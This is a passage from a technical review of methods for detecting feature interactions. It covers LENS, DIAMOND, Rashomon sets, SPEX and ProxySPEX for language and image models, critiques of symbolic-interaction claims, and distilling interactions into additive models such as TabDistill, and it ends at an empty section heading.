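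### The synthetic comparison

Gao and Sun compared LENS with other methods on data from known functions, using 20,000 examples and 20 random seeds. One test used the ten functions from 2018 with 30 features. Two others used 50 features, with three interacting pairs in one and none in the other. DIAMOND's target was 20% and LENS's significance level was 5%, but lowering DIAMOND's target to 5% barely changed its results.

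| Method | Ten functions: share of reported pairs that were false | Ten functions: share of labelled pairs found | Three true pairs: average number reported | No interactions: runs that reported any pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENS, boosted trees | 0% | 62% | 3.0 | 10% |
| LENS, neural network | 0% | 66% | 3.0 | 0% |
| DIAMOND, boosted trees | 7% | 31% | 4.0 | 90% |
| DIAMOND, neural network | 10% | 29% | 3.6 | 65% |
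| FAST | 51% | 90% | 20.0 | 30% |
| H² with 100 refits | 72% | 96% | 73.5 | 100% |
| iLOCO, full retraining | 67% | 60% | 399.1 | 45% |
| iLOCO, small models | 99% | 30% | 487.6 | 100% |

Gao and Sun count a labelled pair as an interaction that matters if its strength is above 2% of the function's standard deviation, which leaves 64 pairs. LENS on boosted trees found 91% of these and reported no false pairs, while DIAMOND found 45%. However, LENS also uses this 2% threshold as its own floor. When the standard for judging was 1%, LENS found between 76% and 81% of the pairs, depending on the model, and DIAMOND found 38%. LENS found more pairs than DIAMOND under both standards, but its 91% depends on using 2%.

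On the ten functions, the share of DIAMOND's reported pairs that were false was below its target, as in Chen and colleagues' own tests. But those tests used only functions that contain interactions. When a function has none, every reported pair is false, and DIAMOND on boosted trees reported at least one pair in 90% of such runs.

Its cutoff rule explains part of this. The standard knockoff method for single features adds 1 to its count of apparent false discoveries, but DIAMOND's formula for pairs does not. If an original pair outranks every pair with a knockoff, the estimated false share is 0/1 = 0, so the pair passes at any target false discovery rate. This would happen in a quarter of datasets without interactions even if every pair were equally likely to rank first. Main effects make it more common. Gao and Sun found that the trees had spread a little of the curved main effects over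 pairs of relevant features, and the knockoffs could not match these pairs.

About half of the pairs kept from FAST's rankings on the ten functions were false. FAST only ranks pairs, so Gao and Sun chose how many to keep, up to 20, by measuring the resulting additive model's accuracy on held-out data. This criterion favours any term that improves predictions, including one that mainly corrects a poorly fitted main effect.

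iLOCO's long lists come partly from what its confidence intervals measure. For a pair that doesn't interact, the score is still a difference between the errors of four separately trained models, which is rarely exactly zero. With enough test rows, an interval can exclude zero because of those training differences. In the version with small models, leaving out a feature also changes how often the other features appear. Little and colleagues' simulations mostly measured how often the true pair ranked first, which would not reveal a long list of false pairs behind it.

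LENS had to compare patterns to keep its lists short. When Gao and Sun required only that both boosted-tree models find an interaction above the floor, without comparing the tables, the procedure reported a pair in every run where the data had no interactions.

### Proxy pairs

Correlated features remain difficult for all of these methods. Gao and Sun tested a function with one interaction, x0x1, and added x2 and x3, noisy copies of x0 and x1 with a correlation of 0.9. A model can partly substitute x2 for x0, x3 for x1, or both, so three other pairs can act as proxies for the true one.

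With boosted trees and 50 features, LENS reported the true pair and two proxy pairs in 19 of 20 runs. With a neural network, it reported only the true pair in 56 of 60 runs across three feature counts. DIAMOND missed the true pair in 45% to 80% of runs with 50 features, depending on the model.

The proxies are wrong about the generating function, which does not use x2 or x3. But they are right about the fitted trees. Suppose a model computes

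(7/8)x0x1 + (1/8)x2x1.

The mixed difference of x2 and x1 from 0 to 1 is 1/8, so the two features interact in this model. This proxy pair is a seventh as strong as the true pair, which is about the ratio Gao and Sun measured in the trees. If the features have mean 0 and variance 1, replacing part of x0 with x2 adds an error of only 0.3% of the product's variance. Avoiding the proxy would therefore barely reduce the training error, and a second model trained the same way is likely to use it too.

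A higher floor cannot reliably remove the proxies. With the floor at 10% of the spread in predictions, nearly all of them disappeared from the trees' lists, but LENS then missed 84% of the interactions that matter on the ten functions. Gao and Sun suggest training the second model with a different algorithm, which might remove proxies that only one algorithm uses. They have not tested this, and it could also remove true interactions that only one algorithm can learn.

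Whether a proxy pair appears depends on the learning algorithm as well as the data. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) reports that random forests relied mainly on one of two near-duplicate features, which made the other appear inactive. The forests also had small interactions between features whose true effects were additive.

### Equally accurate models with different interactions

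Accurate models can also differ for reasons other than correlation. According to *VAR* (2025), the statistician Leo Breiman first noted that many distinct models can perform similarly on the same task. The Rashomon set is the set of models whose error is within a chosen margin of a reference model's error. It is named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

In *Exploring the Cloud of Feature Interaction Scores in a Rashomon Set*, Li and colleagues score the interaction between two features as the rise in error when they randomise both together, minus the rises from randomising each alone. They report the range of this score across many near-optimal models. To find these models, they multiply the inputs of one trained network by different numbers and keep the versions whose error stays within the margin allowed for near-optimal models.

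They applied this to a network that predicts reoffending from the records of 7,214 defendants in Florida. The score for age and prior offences ranged from −0.0012 to 0.0020, so even its sign was uncertain. The width of the range depended heavily on how they looked for models:

| How the researchers varied the network | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from different random starting weights | −0.00001 | 0.00001 |
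| Adjusting the trained weights | −0.00017 | 0.00014 |
| Rescaling the inputs | −0.00122 | 0.00198 |

Ordinary retraining produced almost no disagreement. A deliberate search for models that differ produced the widest range of scores. All of these scores were small compared with the permitted rise in error of 0.05, so the interaction contributed little to accuracy and the data could not determine it precisely.

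Another experiment used a synthetic function in which an AND of 20 features creates 190 of the 193 interacting pairs. A network predicted this function accurately, but its interaction scores separated true from false pairs with an AUC of only 0.56. If each input is equally likely to take either of two values, the AND is true in about one in a million examples, so a network can ignore it with almost no loss of accuracy.

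Li and colleagues found that the score range of each pair they examined passed the detection threshold, and concluded that other accurate models in the set can make up for interactions that one model misses. But the pairs they plotted included one that does not interact in the generating function. If each interaction, including a false one, appears in some accurate model, we cannot use the set to tell which interactions are real.

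One of their illustrations is also misleading. They describe the two formulas for the roots of a quadratic equation as error-free models with different interactions, but the formulas usually give different roots, so they do not predict the same outcome equally accurately.

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) describes the hope behind this approach, which is that some models in the set may reflect the process that generated the data. *VAR* notes that researchers can now, in some cases, list every near-optimal decision tree or additive model, but can only sample near-optimal neural networks. The sampler that Li, Barnard and Deng present in *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability* covers a range of explanations similar to that of exhaustive methods, with up to about 100 times fewer models.

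A single fitted network has a definite set of interactions because its function is fixed, but equally accurate models of the same data may have different interactions. LENS finds interactions that one algorithm learns repeatedly, but accurate prediction may not require them. A sample of networks cannot show that an interaction is necessary, because that would require ruling out every near-optimal model without it. Finding one such model is enough to show that the interaction is unnecessary. For example, if a network uses a proxy pair and an additive model predicts equally well without a term for it, the interaction is real in the network but prediction does not require it.

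## Interactions in language and image models

A house-price model receives the same features for every house, but film reviews differ in the words they use. Researchers therefore usually explain language and image models one input at a time. They treat each word, sentence or image patch as a feature that is either included in the model's input or left out.

### Masking

Researchers mask, or hide, parts of an input. For example, they may replace a word with a placeholder, such as the token for unknown words, or blur a patch of an image. They record the model's output, then repeat with different parts hidden.

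The output has to be a single number. For a classifier, this is usually the score or log-odds of one class. For models that write text, *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) measures how likely the model is to produce its original answer after reading the masked text.

### AND and OR interactions

Suppose a sentiment model outputs 0 when it sees neither word of "not good", −1 when it sees only "not", 2 when it sees only "good" and −2 when it sees both. The interaction is

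−2 − (−1) − 2 + 0 = −3.

This is the mixed difference from hidden to visible. The Möbius interaction extends it to a set S of any size:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T),

where the sum runs over every set T inside S, including the empty set and S itself. Here v(T) is the output when only the words in T are visible, and |S| and |T| are the numbers of words in each set. For three words, one adds the output with all three visible, subtracts the outputs with two visible, adds those with one visible and subtracts the output with none. Game theorists know these values as Harsanyi dividends.

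A Möbius interaction counts only when every word in its set is visible, like an AND gate. The model's output is the sum of the terms that count. With both words visible, "not good" scores 0 − 1 + 2 − 3 = −2. Papers in this area often call the −1 and the 2 first-order interactions, but they are main effects, measured from the fully masked text. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) lists a property that makes the values easy to interpret. If the output rises by c only when all the words in a set are visible, that set's interaction is c and every other interaction is zero.

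AND terms are a clumsy way to describe redundancy. Suppose "superb" and "brilliant" each raise the output by 1, but the two together also raise it by only 1. Describing this takes three AND terms, with a value of 1 for each word and −1 for the pair. A single OR term, which counts when at least one of its words is visible, describes the same effect. For ten interchangeable words, one OR term replaces 1,023 AND terms.

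Allowing both kinds of term has a cost, because the list is no longer unique. If x1 and x2 are 1 for visible words and 0 for hidden ones, then

x1 + x2 = (x1 AND x2) + (x1 OR x2).

A list can therefore contain an AND interaction and an OR interaction between two words that do not interact at all.

### Shapley, Banzhaf and Faith-Shap interactions

Several popular indices are weighted sums of Möbius interactions. They differ in how much of a large set's interaction they pass on to the smaller sets inside it. Suppose three words add 6 to the output when all three are visible and otherwise do nothing:

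| Index | Each word | Each pair | The triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Shapley interaction | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
| Shapley-Taylor, up to pairs | 0 | 2 | not included |
| Faith-Shap, up to pairs | −1 | 3 | not included |

The Banzhaf index averages a pair's mixed difference over all ways of masking the other words. The Shapley index first averages it over the maskings that leave the same number of other words visible, then averages the results across those numbers. Both indices assign a pair half of a three-way interaction that includes it. For a four-way interaction, the Banzhaf index assigns the pair a quarter and the Shapley index assigns it a third.

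Faith-Shap uses the model with terms up to a chosen order that best fits the masked outputs. Kim and Lee (2026), in *TT-FSI*, describe Faith-Shap as the Möbius interaction plus a correction for the larger sets that the model leaves out. In the example, the fitted model predicts −1 with one word visible, 1 with two and 6 with three. The first two predictions should be 0, but no model without a three-word term can match every output in this example.

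*Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) notes that Faith-Shap and Shapley-Taylor both become the Möbius interaction when they include all orders. When they leave out higher orders, a pair's interaction can be 0, 2 or 3 for the same function, so a reported value means little without the name of the index and the highest order it includes.

### Finding interactions among a thousand inputs

Computing every interaction exactly takes 1,024 masks for 10 inputs, 1,048,576 for 20, and 2^1000 for 1,000. Kim and Lee's method computes exact Faith-Shap values for 20 inputs in under ten seconds, but it still needs the model's output for every mask. Even limiting interactions to five inputs is not enough for long texts, since 1,000 words contain about 8 trillion sets of five.

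Kang and colleagues' method, SPEX, assumes that interactions are sparse, meaning that a few account for most of the output. It uses a Fourier transform, which also has one term for each set of words. The term is added when an even number of the set's words are visible and subtracted when an odd number are. In the "not good" example, the constant is −0.25, the terms for "not" and "good" are 1.25 and −0.25, and the pair's term is −0.75. Multiplying the pair's term by 4 gives the Möbius interaction of −3.

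The Fourier transform is less sensitive to noise than the Möbius transform. A Möbius interaction of ten words is a sum of 1,024 outputs, some with a minus sign, so independent errors of about 0.01 in each output produce an error of about 0.32 in the interaction. Fourier terms are averages, and averaging reduces such errors.

SPEX finds the large Fourier terms as follows:

1. Choose eight random mask patterns, combine them in all 256 possible ways and record the outputs. A small Fourier transform of these outputs sorts the terms into 256 bins and adds up the terms in each bin. If only a few terms are large, many bins contain just one of them.
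2. Repeat the measurements after switching certain words between hidden and visible. A term changes sign if the switch affects an odd number of its words, so the pattern of sign changes identifies the set.
3. Decode the pattern with an error-correcting code, which tolerates some interference from small terms in the same bin.
4. Subtract the terms found so far, which may leave a single large term in other bins, and decode again.

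The method does this for three independent choices of patterns. With these settings, it made 21,504 model calls for texts of 12 to 36 inputs and 43,008 for texts of 974 to 1,992 inputs, so the number of calls grows slowly with length.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three datasets. One contained 160 film reviews, which a small language model, DistilBERT, classified as positive or negative. The other two contained 100 questions each, which Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered after reading a passage. The inputs were single words in DROP, which tests arithmetic and comparison, and whole sentences in HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles. The researchers measured faithfulness as the share of variance (R²) that the fitted terms explained across 10,000 new random masks per text:

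| Dataset and number of inputs | Best additive method | Pairwise model | SPEX | Terms in SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 150 |
| Reviews, 64–127 words | 0.66 | too slow | 0.87 | 118 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | too slow | 0.71 | 82 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 77 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | too slow | 0.55 | 36 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 79 |
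| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | too slow | 0.63 | 73 |

Interactions clearly mattered, but a pairwise model achieved most of the improvement where it was feasible. SPEX's main advantage is that it still works when modeling every pair is too slow.

The faithfulness score barely tests small changes to a long text, because a random mask hides about half the words. A 1,000-word review nearly always has between 450 and 550 words left. In a separate test, Kang and colleagues hid only the few inputs that each method ranked as most influential. On long inputs, hiding the ones SPEX ranked highest changed the output more than hiding those ranked highest by the additive methods.

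They also compared the HotpotQA interactions with the sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. SPEX recovered more of these sentences than third-order Faith-Shap did. In one 128-sentence text, the strongest three-way interaction it found consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotations don't record which sentences work together. The score therefore gives a pair of marked sentences full credit even if the model used them separately.

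A case study offers a more direct check. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct usually failed a trick version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is already heading away from the people on the track. SPEX assigned negative effects to many words in the problem's last sentence, an irrelevant remark about stretching. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%.

### Boosted trees as a stand-in

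Tens of thousands of calls per text are too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number by using a pattern in the interactions that SPEX had found. When a set of inputs had a large Fourier term, the sets with one input fewer also had large terms more than 80% of the time, both for film reviews and for images with captions.

ProxySPEX uses this pattern as follows:

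1. Record the model's outputs for a set of random masks.
2. Fit boosted trees that predict the output from the mask. A tree reaches a large set by adding one input at a time, so it learns such patterns easily.
3. Calculate the trees' Fourier terms exactly and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in the tests.
4. Refit the size of those terms to the recorded outputs if this improves predictions.

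A few large AND interactions would produce the same pattern, so the finding does not show that models build large interactions out of smaller ones. For example, suppose an output is 1 when three particular words are all visible and 0 otherwise. The only nonzero Möbius interaction is the triple, but the Fourier terms for the triple, the pairs and the single words all have size 1/8.

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on film reviews, DROP, HotpotQA and captioned images, with between 60 and 512 inputs. For n inputs, they used between 2 and 8 times n log2 n masks, or about 1,300 to 5,300 when n is 100. ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than an additive model, and it matched SPEX with about a tenth of the model calls. Fitting the trees takes time, so the overall speedup was smaller, about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for the larger image model.

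The trees did badly on synthetic functions whose output depended on whether the number of visible inputs, out of five, was odd or even. Such functions have large Fourier terms for sets of five inputs but not for smaller sets. Butler and colleagues warn that interactions computed from the trees may not represent the model if the trees fit it poorly.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a successor called ProxySHAP. It computes Shapley, Banzhaf and related interactions directly from the leaves of the trees, which is much faster for deep trees than using a Fourier transform. It can then estimate the interactions in the trees' errors and add them to the result. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had a lower error than ProxySPEX and the leading regression method.

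The correction improved estimates of pairwise interactions in small and medium-sized problems, but it could make estimates of higher-order interactions worse because those are noisy. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for problems with fewer than 30 inputs, so explanations of long texts still depend on how well the trees approximate the model.

### Quanshi Zhang's symbolic interactions

SPEX and its successors aim to predict a model's outputs from a short list of terms. A group led by Quanshi Zhang at Shanghai Jiao Tong University makes a stronger claim: networks trained on many different tasks reason with a small number of AND and OR patterns. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, tested this on three kinds of network:

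| Networks | Examples | Inputs that could be masked |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 and three sizes of ResNet | 1,000 photographs | 10 regions of an early layer |
| Qwen2.5, distilled DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 language models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters | 100 sentences | 10 words or phrases |
| PointNet, which classifies 3D shapes | 100 motorbikes | 9 parts, such as the seat |

The researchers ran each network on every possible mask, which is 1,024 masks for ten inputs. They then searched for AND and OR terms that matched every output within a set tolerance and had the smallest possible total size. The tolerance was 2% of the average difference between the outputs for the full and the fully masked input.

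Few of the 2,048 terms available for ten inputs were larger than the tolerance. The average number of these larger terms per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1, depending on the network. The 100 largest terms reproduced the masked outputs with an R² of 0.997. Other studies using this approach report similar numbers. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) reports about 50 per input, and *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 50 to 150.

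These counts include main effects. A purely additive function of ten inputs would have ten terms, about the same as the lowest average. The R² of 0.997 also includes the variance explained by main effects, so it does not measure how much the interactions contribute.

### An identity that holds for any function

The group's papers rely heavily on a theorem they call universal matching, which states that all the interactions together exactly reproduce the network's output for every mask. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, conclude that the interactions can roughly count as "primitive inference patterns equivalently used by the DNN". Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, draw a similar conclusion about language models.

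The theorem is just an algebraic identity. The predicted output for a set T of visible words is the sum of the Möbius interactions of all subsets of T. In this sum, the output for any smaller subset R appears equally often with a plus sign and a minus sign, so it cancels, and only the output for T remains.

This argument holds for any set of numbers, not only a network's outputs. If each of the 1,024 masks were given a random number, the 1,024 AND terms would reproduce those numbers exactly. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) adds that the Möbius interaction is the only measure with this property. That is also true for random numbers, because there are as many equations as unknowns. An exact match is therefore no evidence about how a network works.

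The identity does not guarantee a short list, however. Random outputs would need almost as many terms as there are masks, so the finding that 100 terms nearly suffice for real networks is informative. The claims worth testing are that the interactions are sparse and that the same ones recur across inputs and models.

### What the sparsity depends on

The search favours short lists by design, since it minimises the total size of the terms. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that whether the resulting list is short remains an empirical question. They are right that no penalty could compress random outputs into 100 terms. But with 2,048 terms available to match 1,024 outputs, the search can always match them using at most 1,024 terms. A list of 79 terms should therefore be compared with 1,024, not 2,048.

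The penalty also does not remove the ambiguity between AND and OR. The two ways of writing x1 + x2 given earlier both have a total size of 2, so the penalty does not favor the two main effects over the two interactions. More than one short list may therefore predict the outputs well.

Cheng and colleagues provide better evidence that the lists reflect learning. In networks with random starting weights, most of the interaction strength was in medium-sized sets. If the penalty alone produced simple lists, these untrained networks should have had them too. Training first removed the medium-sized interactions and left mainly small sets. Medium-sized and larger sets returned once the networks began to overfit.

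Zhang and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. They average the output over all masks with the same number of visible inputs, and assume that this average rises smoothly as more inputs become visible. This assumption alone does not guarantee sparsity. If random numbers were added to the masked outputs, chosen to sum to zero across all masks with the same number of visible inputs, the averages would not change, but most interactions would no longer be negligible.

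Their upper limit on the number of interactions therefore includes a factor for how far positive and negative interactions of the same order cancel. The factor is 0 if they cancel completely and 1 if they do not cancel at all. The researchers measured this factor rather than deriving it, and it exceeded 0.1 for 96.6% of the inputs to language models and 86.9% of those to image networks. But one has to compute the interactions to find the factor, so one cannot use the theory to predict that a network's list of interactions will be short.

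The interaction also depends on the placeholder, just as it depends on the baseline in Archipelago. If a different placeholder changed only the output for the fully masked text in the "not good" example, from 0 to 1, the interaction would change from −3 to −2. Zhang and colleagues use a placeholder meant to carry no information, but the choice of placeholder varies between studies. Cheng and colleagues describe filling image patches with an average colour, while the August 2026 paper replaces values inside an early layer. For the motorbikes, the paper moves the points of a hidden part to the centre of the shape.

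With only ten inputs, the choice of inputs also affects the result. The researchers divided each photograph into 25 regions but masked only the ten with the strongest activity, so the other 15 stayed visible. For text, they selected meaningful phrases by hand. If "not good" counts as one phrase, the interaction between the two words becomes part of the phrase's main effect of −2.

Kang and colleagues' results suggest that SPEX fits less well as the number of inputs grows. For reviews of 16 to 31 words, it kept 209 terms on average and reached an R² of 0.97. For reviews of more than 1,000 words, it kept 82 terms and reached 0.71. Long texts may involve many weak interactions, or SPEX may need more masks to find them.

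Cheng and colleagues cite a proof that, under certain conditions, the number of sizeable interactions among n inputs grows no faster than n^p, where p is between 1.5 and 2. If the constant factor is 1, this allows between 32 and 100 interactions for ten inputs, which fits the experiments. For 1,000 inputs it allows between 32,000 and a million, which is a tiny fraction of the 2^1000 possible interactions but still too many for a person to read.

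### Do the same interactions recur?

To test whether interactions recur across inputs, Zhang and colleagues used 50 photographs of faces with glasses, each divided into nine parts such as the nose and the left eye. The 100 most frequent interactions in a network that detects glasses covered 83.0% of the interactions found in an average photograph. For motorbikes, the figure was 68.7%.

This shows some regularity, but the test was easy. All the examples came from one category, and people had labelled the parts so that they matched across examples. The 100 interactions were also about a tenth of all possible ones. The measure covers only whether interactions involve the same parts, not whether they have a similar size or even the same sign.

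The comparison between models was stricter because an interaction had to have the same sign in both. The researchers trained two copies of VGG-16 on separate halves of a dataset. For single inputs, more than 70% of the total effect recurred in the second network, but for sets of six inputs, about 33% did. Over all orders, 42.7% of the positive effect and 31.6% of the negative effect recurred, so more than half of each was specific to one network.

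The group's research on fine-tuning supports this. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning a language model first removed many interactions that largely cancelled each other out and rarely appeared in other models. The researchers call these interactions noise. An explanation that matches every masked output must include this noise, so it is hard to treat every interaction it lists as a pattern of reasoning.

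Qin and colleagues found that changing the wording around a question can also change the lists. They applied the same approach to multiple-choice questions and made harmless edits to the prompt, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS". When the model's answer changed, about half of the sizeable interactions reversed sign. In the examples they plotted where the answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% were still unstable. An interaction between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, while one between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed.

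Qin and colleagues interpret this as hidden instability in the models. Part of it may instead come from the method, since AND-OR lists are not unique and large sets amplify small changes in the outputs. One could separate these explanations by using the list from one prompt to predict the masked outputs for the other. If the predictions were accurate, the model would have behaved much the same way on both prompts, and only the list would have changed.

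### What the lists describe

An interaction found by masking applies only to one text or image and its masked versions, whereas a pair term in a GA2M applies to every input. The −3 for "not good" does not show how the model treats "not bad", or "not" and "good" in different sentences. Interactions that appear in many inputs may suggest a general rule, but one would have to test that rule on new inputs.

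The lists do not describe the computation inside the network either. Two networks that give the same outputs on masked inputs have the same Möbius interactions, even if their weights and layers are different. By contrast, Pearce and colleagues, in their study of negation, traced an interaction to the weights of a particular bilinear layer. Zhang and colleagues write that their interactions belong to the network as a whole, not to specific neurons. They also accept that their explanation "is not fully equivalent to the true function the ANN models".

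Masking parts of a network instead of input words can provide some information about its internals. Butler and colleagues switched off attention heads, which combine information from different words, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They took three layers at a time (96 heads) and measured the model's accuracy on history questions for 5,000 random selections of heads. The reduced model was more accurate when they chose which heads to keep with ProxySPEX than with an additive model. Interactions between heads in the same layer were much stronger in the last three layers than in the first three. These results show which heads depend on each other for that set of questions, but not what any of them computes.

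## Moving a network's interactions into a readable model

The interactions that masking finds describe one text or image at a time. In a table of data, every row has the same features, so researchers can take the interactions they find in a strong model, give each one a term in an additive model, and see how much of the strong model's performance returns. Below, the strong model is the teacher and the readable model is the recipient. One can measure how much returns in three ways:

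- **Accuracy:** how well the recipient predicts the outcomes in the data.
- **Agreement in predictions:** how closely the recipient's predictions match the teacher's.
- **Agreement on interactions:** whether the same features interact in both models, and in the same way.

These measures can give very different results. Suppose the outcome is x1 + x2 + x1x2, where each feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and a network has learned x1 + x2 + 0.5x1x2. The network has a squared error of 0.25, compared with 1 for the additive model x1 + x2. A GA2M with a term for the pair, fitted to the data, has an error of 0, so it closes 133% of the gap in accuracy between the additive model and the network. But its predictions differ from the network's by 0.5x1x2, a mean squared difference of 0.25, which is the same as for the additive model. Both the GA2M and the network include an interaction between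 x1 and x2.

### The 2018 test

Tsang and colleagues ran an early version of this experiment. They trained an ordinary network with an extra branch for each feature and ranked its interactions with Neural Interaction Detection, which uses only the network's weights. They then trained an additive network on the same data, with one component for each feature and one for each top-ranked interaction, adding interactions until it matched the original network on validation data.

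| Dataset | Features | Share of the accuracy gap closed | Median number of interaction terms | Average order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 8 | 99% | 2 | 2.0 |
| Bike rentals | 12 | 98.8% | 12 | 4.7 |
| Higgs boson | 30 | 98% | 11 | 4.0 |
| Letters | 16 | 101.1% | 1 | 16 |

The percentages are close to 100 partly because the researchers kept adding terms until the two models matched, so the number of terms and the number of features in each are more informative. On the housing data, two pairwise terms were enough, and a user could plot both. The rental and Higgs models needed about a dozen terms that averaged four or five features each, so a single heat map could not show a typical term.

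The letter model, which separates A–M from N–Z, had a single interaction term containing all 16 features. That term was a network with the same four hidden layers as the original. Together with the branches for single features, it had the original architecture, so the researchers had in effect trained the same network twice. The second network was unsurprisingly as accurate as the first, and its interaction term is just as hard to read as the network it replaced.

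### Recipients that beat their teachers

Enouen and Liu used Archipelago to extract interactions from an ordinary network, then used those interactions in a new additive network. Results for five of the seven datasets they compared are below, along with results for NODE-GA2M, which builds its terms from decision trees with gradual splits and can use every pair of features. Lower error and higher AUC are better.

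| Dataset | Main effects only | Up to pairs | Up to order five | Ordinary network | NODE-GA2M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike Sharing (error) | 0.387 | 0.127 | 0.149 | 0.374 | 0.111 |
| California Housing (error) | 0.378 | 0.302 | 0.272 | 0.283 | 0.222 |
| Song Year (error) | 0.860 | 0.842 | 0.821 | 0.791 | 0.806 |
| MIMIC-III, hospital deaths (AUC) | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.856 | 0.844 | 0.826 |
| Higgs boson (AUC) | 0.771 | 0.795 | 0.802 | 0.823 | 0.811 |

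The additive network beat the ordinary one on every dataset except Song Year and Higgs. On the bike data, the ordinary network was barely better than a model with only main effects, but adding pairs to the main-effects model cut its error to about a third. By the measure used in 2018, the pairs closed 2,000% of the accuracy gap between those two models. A network can evidently help locate an interaction without predicting well itself, so the share of the gap closed is a poor measure of how much of the network the additive model has recovered.

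The most important pair in the bike model was also easy to understand. On working days, rentals peaked at 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., while on other days demand was steady throughout the afternoon. The heat map for that pair and the curve for temperature together explained 84% of the variance in rentals.

Terms of up to five features closed 57% of the gap on Song Year and 60% on Higgs. Enouen and Liu infer that these datasets contain important interactions of more than five features. But NODE-GA2M, which has no terms above pairs, came closer to the ordinary network on both, so much of the shortfall may instead come from pairs that Enouen and Liu's search left out, or from the small networks they used for each term.

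Higher-order terms did help on the housing data. When Enouen and Liu used their search to add three-way terms to NODE-GA2M, its error fell from 0.222 to 0.175. But such terms are harder to display. To show how latitude, longitude and population interact, they drew maps of three regions at two population levels.

### TabDistill

A teacher need not start from scratch on each dataset. TabPFN is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that its developers trained on synthetic tables. It takes a whole training set as input and predicts the outcomes of new rows without further training. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, use it as the teacher in a method called TabDistill:

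1. Give TabPFN the dataset.
2. For each row, hide different combinations of features and use SPEX to find the interactions that affect TabPFN's prediction.
3. Count the rows in which each interaction appears, and keep the most frequent interactions.
4. Fit an EBM to the original data, with a term for each interaction kept.

Ranking interactions by the number of rows they appear in can place a weak interaction that appears in most rows above one that matters greatly for a few.

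Jia and colleagues tested TabDistill on 35 regression and 44 classification datasets, each with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than 10 features. They fitted EBMs with one to eight interactions chosen by TabDistill, FAST or RuleFit, which takes its interactions from the rules in a random forest. They also tried six other versions of TabDistill, each with a different index of interaction strength. They ranked all nine methods on every dataset, and lower ranks are better. The F1 score measures classification accuracy.

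| Method | Mean rank, absolute error | Mean rank, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| TabDistill | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Six other versions of TabDistill | 3.64 to 4.61 | 2.96 to 3.41 |
| FAST | 4.64 | 3.81 |
| RuleFit | 5.16 | 4.31 |

TabDistill's advantage was largest for short lists of interactions. With one interaction, the mean ranks on absolute error were 1.82 for TabDistill, 3.56 for FAST and 6.71 for RuleFit. With eight, they were 4.23 for TabDistill, 4.91 for FAST and 4.71 for RuleFit. On AUC, FAST was slightly ahead of TabDistill with five or six interactions.

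These ranks exaggerate the difference, because seven of the nine methods are versions of TabDistill. Tied methods also appear to all get the best of the places they share. With one interaction, the nine mean ranks on absolute error average 2.5, but they would average 5 if each tied method got the average of those places. Suppose all seven versions choose the same terms and tie, and RuleFit always comes last. When FAST beats them, it ranks first and they rank second. When they beat FAST, they rank first and it ranks eighth. If each happened half the time, the versions of TabDistill would have a mean rank of 1.5 and FAST 4.5, even though neither won more often. We therefore can't tell from the mean ranks how often TabDistill beat FAST, or by how much.

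The comparison also counts terms without considering their size. TabDistill can select three-way terms, while FAST can select only pairs. A three-way term can represent three pairwise interactions as well as the joint one, so a list of eight such terms is far more flexible than a list of eight pairs, but also harder to read. With so few features, an EBM includes every pair by default in a regression problem, so choosing among pairs matters on the regression datasets only to a user who wants a shorter list.

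In a case study of 1,538 advertisements for used Fiat 500 cars, the mean absolute error in price with ten terms each was 536 for TabDistill, 540 for FAST and 546 for RuleFit. Half of TabDistill's terms had three or four features. RuleFit's list contained the same three-way interaction five times, so it had only six different terms.

Jia and colleagues highlight an interaction between longitude, latitude and model type that FAST could not select. They divide the cars into four areas and give the median price of sport and other models in each. From these medians, the mixed difference of latitude and longitude is about −$100 for sport models and $510 for the others, so the three-way difference is about $600. This is small compared with the price gap between sport and other models, which is at least $3,500 in every area. The medians also don't account for age or mileage, so they are weak evidence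 of a three-way interaction.

### How much of TabPFN the terms recover

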